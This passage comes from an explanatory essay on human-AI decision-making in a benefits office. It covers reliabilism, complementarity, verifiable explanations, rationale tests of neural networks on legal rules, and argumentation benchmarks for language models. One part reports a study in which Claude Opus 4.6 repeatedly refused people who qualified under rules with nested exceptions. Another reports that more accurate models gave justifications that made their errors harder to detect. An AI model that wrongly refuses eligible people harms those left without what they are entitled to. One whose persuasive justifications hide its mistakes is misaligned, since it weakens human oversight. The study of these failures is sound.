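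How much a team can gain also depends on how often the person is right when the machine is wrong. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, compared members of the public with GPT-5-mini on tasks that included reading long texts and detecting deception. People were right and the AI wrong on only 8.9 per cent of questions, so a perfect rule for choosing between their answers could have added 8.9 points to the AI's score of 68.9 per cent. The researchers' rule, which relied on stated confidence, added 0.4 points. The AI was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence was little help in deciding which questions to pass to a person.

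### Trusting a good record

According to computational reliabilism, a person's belief is justified if it results from a reliable computational process, even though any single result may be false. A benefits officer who cannot trace how a neural network reached its answer may therefore still be justified in believing it. The philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek proposed this view in 2018, building on Alvin Goldman's theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. *Responsible Assessment of Beliefs Based on Computational Results* (Schmidt and Blatt, 2026) sets out the view and its problems.

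The person also needs grounds for calling the process reliable. Durán and Formanek name four sources:

- tests of whether the program works as intended and fits the world well enough (verification and validation)
- checks on whether its results hold up when conditions vary (robustness analysis)
- its history of successes and failures
- the knowledge of experts

Most of this evidence comes from outside the program, so someone can gather it without following each step of the computation.

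Schmidt and Blatt object that a person's belief never results from a computation alone, because someone has to read and interpret the output. Their example is a rescue robot whose screen labels an object "door, 100%". A novice may conclude that the object is certainly a door, whereas someone who knows the system's limits will be more careful. The same output then feeds a reliable process in one person and an unreliable one in the other. This objection is persuasive. The program's good record does not carry over to the letters the office sends out, because the officer turns 90 right answers into 86.

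They also argue that the required rate of true beliefs depends on the stakes. A driver who remembers that the bank opens on Saturdays may know this well enough if a mistake would mean a small fine, but perhaps not if it would mean disaster. A police officer who uses the robot's radiation map in a suspected bomb laboratory needs a much lower error rate than someone using it in an exercise. Philosophers disagree about whether stakes can affect what a person knows. Someone who thinks stakes cannot do this may still agree to require a lower error rate when they are higher, since higher stakes are a reason to check further before acting on what one knows.

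Most users cannot judge all this themselves, so Schmidt and Blatt want independent certifiers to examine both the system and its users' training. Developers would have to explain to the certifiers the main design choices, the problems they foresee and what they have done about them. Some transparency is therefore still necessary, even on a theory meant to require less of it.

### Judging the team as a whole

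*Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (Ferrario, Facchini and Durán, January 2026) makes a similar proposal, which is to assess the reliability of the interaction between a person and an AI system. An interaction has a task and a protocol, the rules for how the person consults the system and combines its output with their own judgement. A patient or a claimant is justified in accepting the resulting answer if the interaction is reliable.

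Evidence that a human-machine team is reliable includes its past accuracy, with separate figures for different groups of people, and whether its methods meet the standards of the field. It also includes the institution's practices, such as training staff, recording overrides and retesting the team after a software update. If an office replaces its program, last year's accuracy figures become weaker evidence, even if the new program is better, because staff may react to it differently.

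Part of a team's record is its complementarity, meaning that it makes fewer errors than either member alone. Ferrario and colleagues treat this as good evidence of reliability, but not as a requirement. A person who accepts every answer from a perfect machine cannot improve on it, but the two still form a reliable team. Complementarity also does not guarantee reliability, since two members who are each right 40 per cent of the time might reach 50 per cent together and still be useless.

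Complementarity can also cost too much. Ferrario and colleagues count a gain as worthwhile only if

Δ > *λc*

where Δ is the reduction in errors compared with the better member, *c* is the cost of the interaction, and *λ* is the improvement the institution demands per unit of cost. Suppose the officer whose team scores 96 is less accurate alone than the program. The team then avoids six errors per 100 claims. If the checks take 20 hours and the office demands one error avoided for every four hours, it needs to avoid five, so the checks are worthwhile. If they take 30 hours, they are not.

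An unreliable machine can belong to a reliable team if the protocol limits the harm its errors do. In an example from Ferrario and colleagues, Jack, a mathematics student, uses a free chatbot that often makes plausible mistakes. He asks it for intermediate steps and alternative calculations, tries unusual cases, and checks the results against textbooks. Jack catches many of the chatbot's errors, and it sometimes catches his. A classmate who has seen this process work over time has some reason to accept their joint answers, though not the chatbot's answers alone. Ferrario and colleagues still rate the pair's overall reliability as low, because nobody has tested the chatbot for this use and no institution oversees it.

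Even a very inaccurate machine can improve a team's accuracy if its errors are easy to recognise. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) describes a hypothetical team of Avery, who classifies images with 80 per cent accuracy, and an AI that is right only 10 per cent of the time. If Avery can always tell when the AI is right, the team's accuracy is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82, which is better than either alone.

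### When explanations help

Researchers usually call reliance appropriate when a person follows good advice and rejects bad advice. Fok and Weld point out that nobody can apply this test until the outcome is clear. Suppose two loan applicants have identical files, the AI recommends both, and only one repays. By this test, the loan officer should have followed the advice for one and rejected it for the other, although nothing in their files distinguished them. Fok and Weld prefer to judge the strategy, and define reliance as appropriate if the person follows the AI when it can be expected to do better than they would. Someone who is right 60 per cent of the time should defer to an AI that is right 99.999 per cent of the time, even if the AI turns out to be wrong this time. This definition judges the loan officer more fairly, but the lender still has to count outcomes to find out how many errors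 got through.

A person who always defers to the machine because of its record can never do better than the machine. To do better, the person needs some way to tell which of the machine's answers are wrong. Fok and Weld argue that explanations help only to the extent that they let the person verify the answer.

They illustrate this with a maze. If an AI says that there is a way through and draws the path, a person can check it much faster than they could solve the maze. But if the path runs into a wall, that does not prove that there is no other way out. The check would also fail if the AI said which of three exits is closest and drew only the path to that one, because the person would still have to find the paths to the other two.

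Many explanations in experiments instead show which features of a case influenced the AI. A highlighted phrase in a film review may show why the AI called the review positive, but the review may still be negative. In the benefits office, a recommendation that names the year with a missing contribution gives the officer something to look up, whereas a chart showing that contributions made up 40 per cent of the score does not.

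Fok and Weld list 29 tasks from earlier studies. In the five where they judge that the explanation let people verify the AI's advice, the human-AI team did better than either the human or the AI alone. The team did so in only three of the other 24, and in those three it also did so when people saw the AI's advice and confidence scores without an explanation. But Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known, so the list illustrates their argument more than it tests it.

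Later studies mostly support them. Zhu, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Justified or Just Convincing?*, had 19 students judge whether a model's answers to competition-level maths problems were right. The students were correct 83.6 per cent of the time when they saw only the answer, and 80.9 per cent when they also saw the model's justification. In larger tests with other language models as the readers, the more accurate models tended to give justifications that made errors harder to detect. Adding outside information, such as a comparison with other attempts at the problem or the result of a fact-check, helped, but rewriting the justifications in a different style did not.

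People seem to value material they can check. In a fact-checking experiment with 208 people, reported in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants found the underlying evidence more useful than the AI's explanations, whether or not the AI's advice was correct. *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026) compares ways of helping people check answers about a document. Extracted passages and AI-written explanations both saved time without lowering accuracy, but the explanations made people rely on the AI more. Making an AI's work easier to check does not guarantee that people will judge it more accurately. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), a new display of an AI agent's work helped people find errors faster and made them more confident, but not meaningfully more accurate.

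The two meta-analyses appear to conflict on explanations. The 2024 one found no significant effect, while the 2026 one links explanations to larger gains over people working alone. Fok and Weld's argument is consistent with both results. If explanations make people more willing to accept advice, they will raise the scores of people who perform worse than the AI, without helping anyone catch its mistakes. The 2026 link is also only a correlation across studies that differ in many other ways.

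### A test with parole decisions

An explanation might also warn people about a machine's general faults. Daish, Dix and colleagues tried this in a parole experiment, *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (November 2026). They showed 48 members of the US public profiles based on real criminal records and asked them to grant or deny parole. Half of the candidates had gone on to reoffend, and the researchers had rearranged the records so that race and sex did not predict reoffending.

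Each participant decided some cases alone, some with an AI recommendation, and some with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's racial bias. The order varied between participants. There was no real AI. The researchers balanced the recommendations so that half were right, and generated the charts at random, with half showing high bias and half low.

| | Alone | With recommendation | With recommendation and chart |
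|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per participant | 8 | 16 | 32 |
| Accuracy | 60.2% | 59.4% | 59.8% |
| Denied candidates who had reoffended | 45.3% | 53.5% | 62.8% |
| Accuracy gap between male and female candidates | 24.5 points | 17.2 points | 11.0 points |
| Accuracy gap between Black and white candidates | 26.6 points | 16.7 points | 11.1 points |
| Usability score (out of 100) | 75.8 | 72.8 | 65.2 |

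Accuracy and agreement with the AI did not change significantly. Agreement was 58.9 per cent without the chart and 56.6 per cent with it. But participants' denials became more precise and the gaps between groups shrank. Daish and colleagues conclude from this that the charts made people fairer.

The number of decisions may explain the shrinking gaps. Daish and colleagues took the absolute difference between each participant's accuracy for two groups, and chance alone makes such differences larger when there are fewer decisions. Someone with a 60 per cent chance of being right about every candidate, regardless of sex or race, would show an average gap of about 27 percentage points over eight decisions, 19 over 16, and 14 over 32. The reported accuracy gaps are no larger than this in any condition. This calculation suggests that the unequal numbers of decisions were not harmless, although the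 researchers had judged them so after running a simulation before the study.

The figures for denials have a similar weakness. Half the candidates had reoffended and participants were right about 60 per cent of the time, so more than half of all denials made without AI must have been correct. The reported 45.3 per cent is lower because it averages each participant's own percentage, and a single decision can greatly change the percentage for someone who denied parole only once or twice.

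Fok and Weld would predict the flat accuracy, because a chart of the AI's overall bias does not help anyone verify whether a particular candidate will reoffend. But the experiment could hardly have proved them wrong, because the advice was right half the time, no better than chance, and the randomly generated charts could not show participants when to follow it. A stronger test would use a real model, charts of its actual errors, and the same number of decisions in each condition.

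## What is a good reason for a decision, and how can one test whether a system uses it?

A reason that justifies a decision may not be what caused it. Suppose a man of 63 claims the benefit that pays for visits to a spouse in hospital, and the officer refuses him. Men qualify at 65, so the age rule justifies the refusal. But the officer may have refused only because the queue was long, which would be a cause of the decision but would not justify it. The man gets the same letter either way. If the officer also refuses the next claimant, a man of 66 who is otherwise eligible, that suggests the officer was not applying the age rule.

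Ideally, the reason that justifies a decision is also one of its causes. The requirement to give reasons for beliefs concerns justification, so the reasons an agent states may not have influenced it. This includes reasons that a language model writes out itself.

In machines, too, the cause of an answer can differ from a good reason for it. In *Rationale Discovery and Explainable AI*, Steging, Renooij and Verheij cite an image classifier that labelled a husky a wolf because there was snow in the background. The snow caused the answer, but it is no reason to call an animal a wolf. If every wolf in the test pictures had stood in snow and every husky on grass, the classifier could have scored 100 per cent. In *Responsible AI*, a seminar talk at Imperial College London, Steging cites a case with worse consequences, the Dutch childcare benefit scandal. The authorities wrongly accused 26,000 parents,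 and their risk-assessment system made wrong predictions for wrong reasons.

### Reasons that can lose to other reasons

A reason can be good and still lose to an exception. Dutch law on wrongful acts, known as tort law, has several exceptions of this kind. Steging and colleagues write its rules on when someone must repair damage as a formula with ten yes-or-no facts:

duty to repair = damage AND causal link AND imputable AND unlawful AND NOT (breach of a statutory duty AND that duty was not meant to prevent this damage)

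imputable = fault OR imputable by law OR imputable by common opinion

unlawful = breach of unwritten law OR (breach of a statutory duty AND NOT justified) OR (violation of a right AND NOT justified)

An act is imputable if the law can lay it at the person's door. Justification is an exception, because it cancels two of the three routes to unlawfulness. Here is how it might come up when someone breaks down a neighbour's door:

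- Argument A, from the owner: you broke my door, which violated my property right, so you acted unlawfully.
- Argument B, from the neighbour: smoke was coming from your house, so I was justified.
- Argument C, from the owner: you could see that the smoke came from my barbecue, so there was no emergency.

B attacks A, and C attacks B. In 1995 the computer scientist Phan Minh Dung proposed a way to work out which arguments to accept in such a dispute. It ignores their content and records only which argument attacks which. A set of arguments defends an argument if, for each of its attackers, the set contains an argument that attacks the attacker. *Incorporating argumentation frameworks for LLM decision-making* (2026) gives a standard procedure, which starts with an empty set and repeats one step until nothing changes:

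E₀ = ∅, and Eₖ₊₁ = all arguments that Eₖ defends

An argument without attackers needs no defence, so it enters in the first round. In the quarrel about the door:

- E₁ = {C}, because nothing attacks C.
- E₂ = {A, C}, because only B attacks A, and C attacks B.
- E₃ = {A, C}, so the procedure stops.

The owner's argument stands. Before anyone mentioned the barbecue, the procedure would have accepted B and rejected A. Now it accepts A again, which researchers call reinstatement. To win compensation, the owner must still show damage, a causal link and imputability.

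The procedure is cautious, so if two witnesses call each other liars and nobody else speaks, it accepts neither claim. It also doesn't check facts, and accepts C only because the neighbour has not answered it. On this account, a good reason is one that survives the objections people have actually raised. Other versions of the framework rank arguments by the values they promote, so some attacks fail.

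### Six rules, two of them ignored

To test whether a trained system has learned a sound rationale, and not just the right answers, Steging and colleagues repeated and extended Bench-Capon's 1993 experiment with the hospital-visit benefit. A claimant is eligible only if all six rules hold:

1. The claimant has reached pension age, which is 60 for women and 65 for men.
2. The claimant paid at least four of the last five contributions.
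3. The claimant is the patient's spouse.
4. The claimant is not absent from the UK.
5. The claimant has less than £3,000 in capital.
6. The claimant lives less than 50 miles from the hospital if the patient is staying there, or at least 50 miles away if the patient is an out-patient.

The last rule is awkward to learn because distance alone predicts nothing. Living 30 miles away helps one claimant and disqualifies another.

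The researchers generated artificial claimants, each with the 12 relevant facts and 52 irrelevant numbers, and trained small neural networks to tell who was eligible. They repeated every run 50 times. They used two kinds of training data, and half the claimants in each were eligible. In the ordinary data, they made each ineligible claimant break one chosen rule and filled in the facts for the other rules at random, so most broke several rules, 4.1 on average. In the near-miss data, every ineligible claimant broke exactly one rule.

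To test a single rule, the researchers generated 40,000 claimants who met the other five rules and varied only the facts that this rule depends on, so a network can do well only if it has learned the rule. They built one set for the age rule and another for the distance rule. These are the accuracies for networks with one hidden layer; deeper networks performed similarly.

| Training data | Ordinary test | Near-miss test | Age rule alone | Distance rule alone |
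|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,400 ordinary cases | 99.0% | 72.4% | 52.1% | 50.1% |
| 2,400 near-miss cases | 96.1% | 90.5% | 86.4% | 85.8% |
| 50,000 ordinary cases | 99.8% | 81.0% | 60.2% | 64.4% |
| 50,000 near-miss cases | 99.6% | 98.5% | 98.5% | 97.2% |

A network that was right 99 per cent of the time had learned almost nothing about age or distance. It scored the same as a coin toss on the distance rule, and on the age rule it did worse than a system that refused everyone, which would have scored 57.5 per cent.

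With these data, the networks had little to gain from learning the age and distance rules. A claimant with random facts meets all four of the other rules (contribution, spouse, absence and capital) only about once in 70 times, so those four exclude nearly everyone who is too young or lives at the wrong distance. Bench-Capon had already shown that four of the six rules are enough to classify 98.95 per cent of ordinary cases correctly.

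Steging and colleagues confirmed that the networks could learn both rules. When they made eligibility for the benefit depend only on the age and distance rules and removed the irrelevant numbers, networks trained on ordinary data scored 98 per cent or more on each rule.

Near-miss training helped because each refusal now depended on a single rule. It also moved the networks' cut-off points. Even after such training, Bench-Capon's networks switched from refusal to approval at about age 45 for women and 50 for men. In the repeat with 50,000 near-miss cases, the switch came at 60 and 65. With only 2,400 cases, though, near-miss training lowered accuracy on the ordinary test from 99.0 to 96.1 per cent, so an office choosing between these two networks by that score would pick the one that ignores age.

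Whether this would do any harm depends on who applies. Many of those who are wrong about their eligibility will have misjudged one rule, like the man of 63, and the networks failed in these cases. Young, wealthy people who are not married to the patient rarely claim a pensioner's benefit for visiting a spouse. Steging and colleagues consider the ordinary data the more realistic of the two because they control it less, but that seems doubtful for a benefits office.

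### An exception the networks missed

The benefit is fictional and its rules have no exceptions, so Steging and colleagues turned to the tort-law formula. Its ten facts allow 1,024 cases, 112 of which create a duty to repair. Networks trained on 5,000 examples, which covered nearly every case, were almost perfect, and those trained on 500, which covered about a third, still scored 98 to 99 per cent on ordinary tests.

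Steging and colleagues then tested imputability alone, using the 128 cases that meet every other condition. The act is imputable in all but 16 of these. Networks with three hidden layers gave an average output of 0.875 on those 16, where the right answer was 0. The researchers conclude that the networks wrongly found the act imputable in 87.5 per cent of these cases, which would be 14 of the 16. Their reported accuracy of 91.45 per cent on all 128 cases implies about 11 errors, which is still most of the 16.

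The 91.45 per cent is only about four points above the 87.5 per cent that answering "imputable" every time would score. In the seminar talk, Steging also gives a correlation of 0.26 between the networks' answers and the right ones, on a scale where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

Counting the cases shows how an ordinary test could miss this. Only 16 of the 912 cases without a duty to repair fail on imputability alone. A network that ignored imputability would therefore score about 99.1 per cent on the ordinary test, in which half the cases have a duty to repair. By the same count, a training set of 500 examples contains only about four that could teach the network the role of imputability. It contains about 15 that fail on unlawfulness alone, and the networks did learn that condition better.

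### Using the right facts in the wrong way

Developers often try to explain a trained network's output with tools that show which facts mattered to it. Two common ones are LIME and SHAP. LIME makes many small changes to a case, records how they affect the output, and fits a simple formula to the results. SHAP divides the output among the facts of the case, using a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players.

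Steging and colleagues applied both to the benefit networks, whose faults they already knew. For the network trained on 2,400 ordinary cases, SHAP helped reveal the faults, since sex and patient type were missing from the 20 most important facts and distance ranked with the irrelevant numbers. For the network trained on 50,000 ordinary cases, SHAP rated patient type and distance as important, as they should be, and the irrelevant numbers as unimportant, so an inspector would have seen nothing wrong. Yet this network scored only 64 per cent on the distance rule, so it used distance, but not in the way the rule requires.

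A list of important facts is therefore weaker than a reason. For example, "distance mattered" is true of both the correct rule and its exact opposite. These tools can expose a bad rationale when a relevant fact is missing or an irrelevant one ranks high, but a sensible-looking list doesn't show that the rationale is good.

### A three-step test

From these experiments Steging and colleagues derive a general method:

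1. Measure the system's accuracy on ordinary cases, and go on only if it is high enough for the purpose.
2. With someone who knows the field, choose an element of the right rationale and build a set of cases in which it alone settles the outcome.
3. Run the system on those cases, and compare both its score and its pattern of outputs with what the rule requires.

If the system fails a test, its developers can adjust the training data and test it again. The method resembles unit testing in software, where programmers check each part of a program on inputs with known answers. It requires no access to the system's workings, so an office could also use it on people. For example, the office could give its officers invented files in which a man of 63 meets every rule except the one on age, and see how many they approve.

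The choice of test cases can hide a mistake. The age test set for the full benefit included only ages that are multiples of five. A network that approved women from the age of 56 would have scored perfectly, because the set had no women between 55 and 60. Checking its outputs at every age would reveal the mistake.

The main limit is that someone must already know the right rule. Anyone who knows the whole rule could program it directly, and Steging and colleagues admit that if all the cases are available, a lookup table could replace the network. Steging's advice for fields without a complete set of rules is to "test what you do know". For example, an office may not be able to list everything that makes a claim suspicious, but it can be certain that the claimant's nationality should make no difference. It can then change only the nationality in a set of files and check whether the risk scores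 change. If they don't, the office has ruled out one bad reason but still knows little about the system's other reasons.

Any mistake in the known rule also becomes a mistake in the test. The tort-law formula denies compensation whenever someone has breached a statutory duty that was not meant to prevent the damage, even if they also breached an unwritten duty of care that was meant to prevent it. A lawyer could reasonably object that the second breach should be enough for compensation. A network that had learned the lawyer's reading would score lower on the test.

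*Aligning designed and learning systems for responsible hybrid intelligence*, Utrecht University's description of the project behind this work, includes the further aim of developing procedures that let a user guide a system towards correct knowledge. The experiments only partly achieve this aim. The researchers, not users, rebuilt the training data, which they could do because they had written the generator.

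### When an expert reads the machine's grounds

Nobody can write out a complete rule for when a state violates human rights. One way to test a system's reasons without such a rule is to extract the passages that led to its prediction and ask a lawyer whether they amount to a reason. Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026), in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, tried this with judgments of the European Court of Human Rights.

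They first had to repair the data. In one widely used collection, 3,549 training cases were labelled "no violation", but only 652 were true non-violations. Most of the others were cases the court had declared inadmissible without deciding whether a violation had occurred. They built a new collection and trained LEGAL-BERT, a fairly small language model for legal text, to predict whether the court had found a violation. Its F1 score, which reflects both missed cases and false alarms, was 0.77 out of 1.

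They then extracted rationales, here meaning fragments of the case text, in two ways. The first method, MaRC, learns to blank out as much of the text as possible while keeping the prediction the same. The second, ISR, scores the words in several ways and picks, for each case, the fragments whose removal changes the prediction most. Two measures show how far such fragments drove the prediction:

sufficiency = 1 − max(0, confidence on the full text − confidence on the fragments alone)

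comprehensiveness = max(0, confidence on the full text − confidence on the text without the fragments)

If the model is 90 per cent confident on the full text, 80 per cent on the fragments alone and 30 per cent on the text without them, sufficiency is 0.9 and comprehensiveness is 0.6. After adjusting both measures for how the model treats a blank text, Namazov and colleagues found that MaRC scored 0.61 on sufficiency and 0.78 on comprehensiveness, compared with 0.25 and 0.45 for randomly chosen fragments. ISR clearly beat random choice only on comprehensiveness, where it scored 0.62.

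For ten cases, one legal expert selected the passages that supported the court's finding of a violation. A second expert read these passages and those selected by ISR and MaRC, without the rest of the text, and judged whether each set supported the finding and was enough to reach it. ISR's fragments failed both tests in nine of the ten cases, and MaRC's failed both in seven. Many were disconnected bits of text, such as "agreement . 7 . on" from a dispute over a Moscow flat. The first expert had chosen whole paragraphs that described the events in order, using fewer words in total than MaRC.

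MaRC's fragments changed the model's prediction, so they did reasonably well as causes by the two measures, but in most cases the expert could not recognise them as reasons. The model may predict violations from superficial signs, or the extraction methods may cut up sensible passages so badly that they lose their meaning. The study's results do not show which explanation is correct. The study used ten cases, one expert judge and a model much weaker than current ones. Using three larger language models in place of the expert did not solve the problem of cost, because their agreement with the expert was fair at best.

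### Puzzles about lying witnesses

Modern language models can argue in plain language, so one can test directly whether they weigh reasons and exceptions correctly. *Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2025) presents such a test, based on Dung's argumentation framework. Each puzzle tells the model to believe witnesses unless someone testifies that they are lying. For example, Alice says that the train is late, Bob says that Alice is lying, and the model must decide whether to believe that the train is late.

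In the simplest puzzles, the witnesses form a chain, each accusing the one before. The last witness has no accuser, so the model should believe that witness, disbelieve the one before, and keep alternating back to Alice. The answer is yes if the number of witnesses is odd and no if it is even. The researchers made chains of 1 to 25 witnesses, with 100 versions of each.

In the branching puzzles, several lines of accusation lead to Alice. Suppose Bob and Charlie both call Alice a liar, and Dan calls Charlie a liar. Dan discredits Charlie, but nobody accuses Bob, so the model should not believe Alice. In general, it should believe Alice only if every branch has an even number of witnesses. There are 508 such structures with up to 15 witnesses. The researchers made five versions of each and shuffled the order of the statements.

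The design improves on a fixed list of questions because a program draws the names and statements at random, so a model cannot have memorised the answers, and because researchers can make the puzzles harder by adding witnesses. Dung's method gives each puzzle exactly one right answer.

| Model | Chains | Branching | Branching, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 54.4% | 74.6% | 83.4% |
| GPT-4o | 72.3% | 51.8% | 75.4% |
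| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 64.6% | 46.5% | 75.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 60.3% | 58.5% | 79.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 58.8% | 33.6% | 61.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 77.3% | 86.8% | 89.7% |
| Always the commoner answer | 52.0% | 91.2% | 91.2% |

The last row shows the score for always giving the same answer. The right answer is "no" for 91 per cent of branching puzzles, so all six models would have scored higher by always answering "no".

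On the chains, the models tended to accept the first statement. GPT-4o-mini failed with only two witnesses. It answered that nothing supported Bob's accusation, although under the puzzle's rules a witness nobody accuses should be believed. GPT-4o solved the two-witness chain but failed most chains with a larger even number of witnesses. In the example with Dan, it followed the line from Dan through Charlie to Alice and mentioned Bob, but left him out of the conclusion. When the researchers listed the same statements in reverse order, it got the answer right. The models also gave different answers to puzzles that had the same structure but different names. The researchers did not repeat identical prompts, so some of this variation may be chance.

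The seventh model, OpenAI's o1-preview, was an early model trained to reason at length before answering. It solved all 75 chains it attempted. It sometimes used the odd-even pattern, which is sound for chains but not for branching puzzles. On 262 branching puzzles that GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet had failed, it made 22 mistakes, and in each of them it accepted a first witness's statement when it should not have.

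The benchmark scores only the final yes or no, and the benefit experiments show that a model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning. Steging and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and leave the reasoning itself for later study.

### Newer models and harder arguments

All seven models are now well out of date. *ArgGYM* (Deveci, Tan Çalık and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models, some of them recent, on 1,440 harder problems. The arguments in these problems are built from premises and rules, and some outrank others. An argumentation program computes the correct answers. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash did best, completely solving 82.4 per cent of the problems, with 88.1 per cent in the simplest third and 76.5 per cent in the most complex third. The next best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, solved 62.9 per cent, and the best model from outside Google solved 45 per cent. *ArgGYM* did not test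 Anthropic's models or OpenAI's commercial ones, so these results do not show how well the strongest models perform.

Gemini 3.8 Flash was weakest at diagnosing defeats, which means finding where the support for a rejected claim fails and which counterarguments are responsible. It gave a complete diagnosis in 57.5 per cent of cases, though most of its incomplete diagnoses were largely right. A refused claimant needs a complete diagnosis, because a letter that names only two of the three grounds for refusal may lead them to correct those two, apply again and be refused again.

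Training improved some skills far more than others. When Deveci and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on fresh problems with automatic marking, its overall score rose from 20.4 to 53.3 per cent. Its score rose from 24.4 to 80 per cent on tasks that involve changing a set of arguments to get a required result, such as defeating or rescuing a claim, but only from 16.4 to 26.6 per cent on tasks that involve analysing arguments. This imbalance is a concern in a hybrid system, because the model becomes much better at making a case than at judging one.

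Legal writing that cites sources is harder to mark automatically. *CourtReasoner* (2025) had models argue both sides of disputes drawn from US court opinions and found that more than 60 per cent of the outputs from leading models contained invalid arguments.

Exceptions to exceptions remained a weak point in early 2026. *Confidently Wrong* (Simpson, Kozak and Doake, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on rules of the form "A is required unless B applies, unless C overrides B". In March, the model got 61 of 68 cases right under an invented law for certifying spacecraft crew and equipment. The researchers ran the seven failures ten times each, and the model got all 70 runs wrong, always by refusing someone or something that qualified. A prompt that told it to consider each exemption separately cut the wrong refusals from seven to four but added 20 wrong approvals.

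In April most of these failures had disappeared, although the model had the same name and the supplier had announced no new version. An unannounced change could also introduce faults, so an office that relies on such a model would have to repeat its rationale tests regularly, not only when the supplier announces an update.

Simpson and colleagues work for a company that sells an alternative, in which a language model drafts the rules and a conventional program applies them. Their program got a perfect score on their own 225 cases, as expected, because it applied the same rules that define the right answers. Stronger evidence is that it also beat three leading models on 949 cases from LegalBench, an independent collection of legal tasks.

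*ABDA-NL* (2026) divides the work in a similar way using arguments. A program builds the arguments and attacks and computes which ones to accept, while a language model answers questions about the documents and translates a user's plain English into a proposed formal rule. The translation is then the weak point. *DeonticBench* (2026), a test of reasoning with legal rules, found that models often wrote logic programs that ran but gave the wrong answer. But people can inspect a written rule before applying it. An officer can see that it sets the pension age for women at 45, whereas finding this out from Bench-Capon's networks required a special set of test cases.

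## How can an action be explained by the values it serves?

The rules of the hospital-visit benefit determine who is eligible, but they may let an officer either pay at once or wait for the hospital's records. To explain either choice, the officer has to say what that choice was meant to promote or protect.

### Goals, norms and values

Suppose the officer pays at once and a supervisor asks why. The officer could cite a goal: "So that she could buy a ticket for tomorrow." The officer could also cite a norm, a rule that requires, permits or forbids something: "The guidance lets us pay on a signed statement." Or the officer could cite a value: "Helping people quickly matters more here than ruling out every mistake."

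The value explains why the officer paid instead of waiting. The goal does not explain why the officer risked public money to achieve it. The norm allowed the officer to pay, but the same guidance also allowed waiting. Knowing the value also gives the supervisor some idea of what the officer will do with the next claim.

Values matter even more when someone breaks a norm. Langley (2019), in *Explainable, Normative, and Justified Agency*, describes a driver who takes a friend with a ruptured appendix to hospital. The driver speeds, runs red lights and drives on the pavement, while taking care not to hit other cars. Wanting to arrive quickly is a poor defence, since a getaway driver wants much the same. The traffic laws don't help either, because they forbid driving this way. The driver's defence is that saving a life mattered more than obeying those laws or being polite to other road users.

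Langley also treats that priority as a social norm, so norms and values are not sharply distinct. In practice, we can ask whether an action complied with a norm, but for a value we ask how far the action served it and how much it set back other values.

### Arguing for an action

Atkinson and Bench-Capon (2007), in *Action-Based Alternating Transition Systems for Arguments about Action*, use a scheme that combines goals and values in one argument. In the officer's case it runs as follows:

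1. In the current circumstances (the claimant cannot afford tomorrow's fare),
2. the office should do this (pay her today),
3. which will bring about new circumstances (she has the money tonight),
4. which will achieve a goal (she can visit her husband tomorrow),
5. which will promote a value (prompt help).

The scheme separates the new circumstances from the goal because an action changes many things, only some of which matter to the person acting. It separates the goal from the value because people can share a goal for different reasons. For example, a hospital manager might also want the visit, but in order to help the patient recover sooner and free a bed.

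An argument of this form justifies the action only provisionally. Atkinson and Bench-Capon list 16 critical questions that an opponent can use to challenge the argument, and sort them by what the two sides disagree about.

| Disagreement about | Number of questions | Examples from the benefits office |
|---|---|---|
| How to describe the problem | 8 | Would paying today get her the money tonight? Does a visit tomorrow count as prompt help? Is prompt help a legitimate value for this office? |
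| The facts of the situation | 1 | Is it true that she cannot afford the fare? |
| Which action to choose | 7 | Could the office help as quickly in another way, such as a travel voucher? Does paying now harm another value? Does it rule out something else worth doing? |

They add a seventeenth question for cases in which the result depends on someone else, which is whether the other agent will do its part. This matters in any hybrid system. The program can recommend payment at noon, but if the officer doesn't release it until Monday, the claimant will have no money tonight.

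The question about legitimacy addresses a gap in the Groningen requirements. An official can meet the requirements as worded by citing the value of keeping foreigners out. Under the scheme, however, an opponent can reply that this value should not count at all.

To make the scheme precise enough for a program, Atkinson and Bench-Capon model a situation as a set of states with actions leading from one to another. For each value, they label each step between states with a plus if it promotes the value, a minus if it demotes it, or an equals sign if it does neither. Paying today might have a plus for prompt help and a minus for accuracy. A program can then check whether an action harms other values by looking for minus signs. It can also build arguments against an action that would demote a value. *Value-based Practical Reasoning* (2022) does the same for whole plans, with one kind of argument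 supporting a plan and another blocking it.

The original scheme considered only the state immediately after the action. But if the claimant turns out to be ineligible, the worst harm comes weeks later, when the office takes the money back. Atkinson and Bench-Capon later pointed out this limitation in *Taking the Long View* and extended the scheme to longer-term consequences. Oren, in *Argument Schemes for Normative Practical Reasoning*, extended the approach to norms, so that an argument can appeal to an obligation or a prohibition as well as a goal.

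People and machines can ask each other the same questions. In an example from *Towards Dialogues for Joint Human-AI Reasoning and Value Alignment* (2024), the options are holidays and the value is pleasure. The person asks whether one option would demote some other value, and uses the question to raise unethical labour practices.

### When an objection fails

In Dung's method for settling disputes between arguments, an attack succeeds unless another argument defeats the attacker. Bench-Capon argues in *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks* that this is wrong for many moral and legal disputes. For example, one person may want higher income tax to promote equality, while another opposes it because they think the state should reward enterprise. Their arguments conflict, but neither person has to give way, even if each accepts that the other's value is a good one.

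Bench-Capon therefore attaches a value to each argument and ranks the values. The ranking belongs to an audience, the people whom the arguments are meant to persuade. The rule is:

A defeats B if A attacks B and the audience does not rank B's value above A's

An attack fails if the attacked argument serves a value the audience ranks higher than the attacker's. It succeeds if both arguments serve the same value, or if the audience has no preference between their values. Bench-Capon treats a statement of fact as free of values, so such a statement can defeat any argument it attacks.

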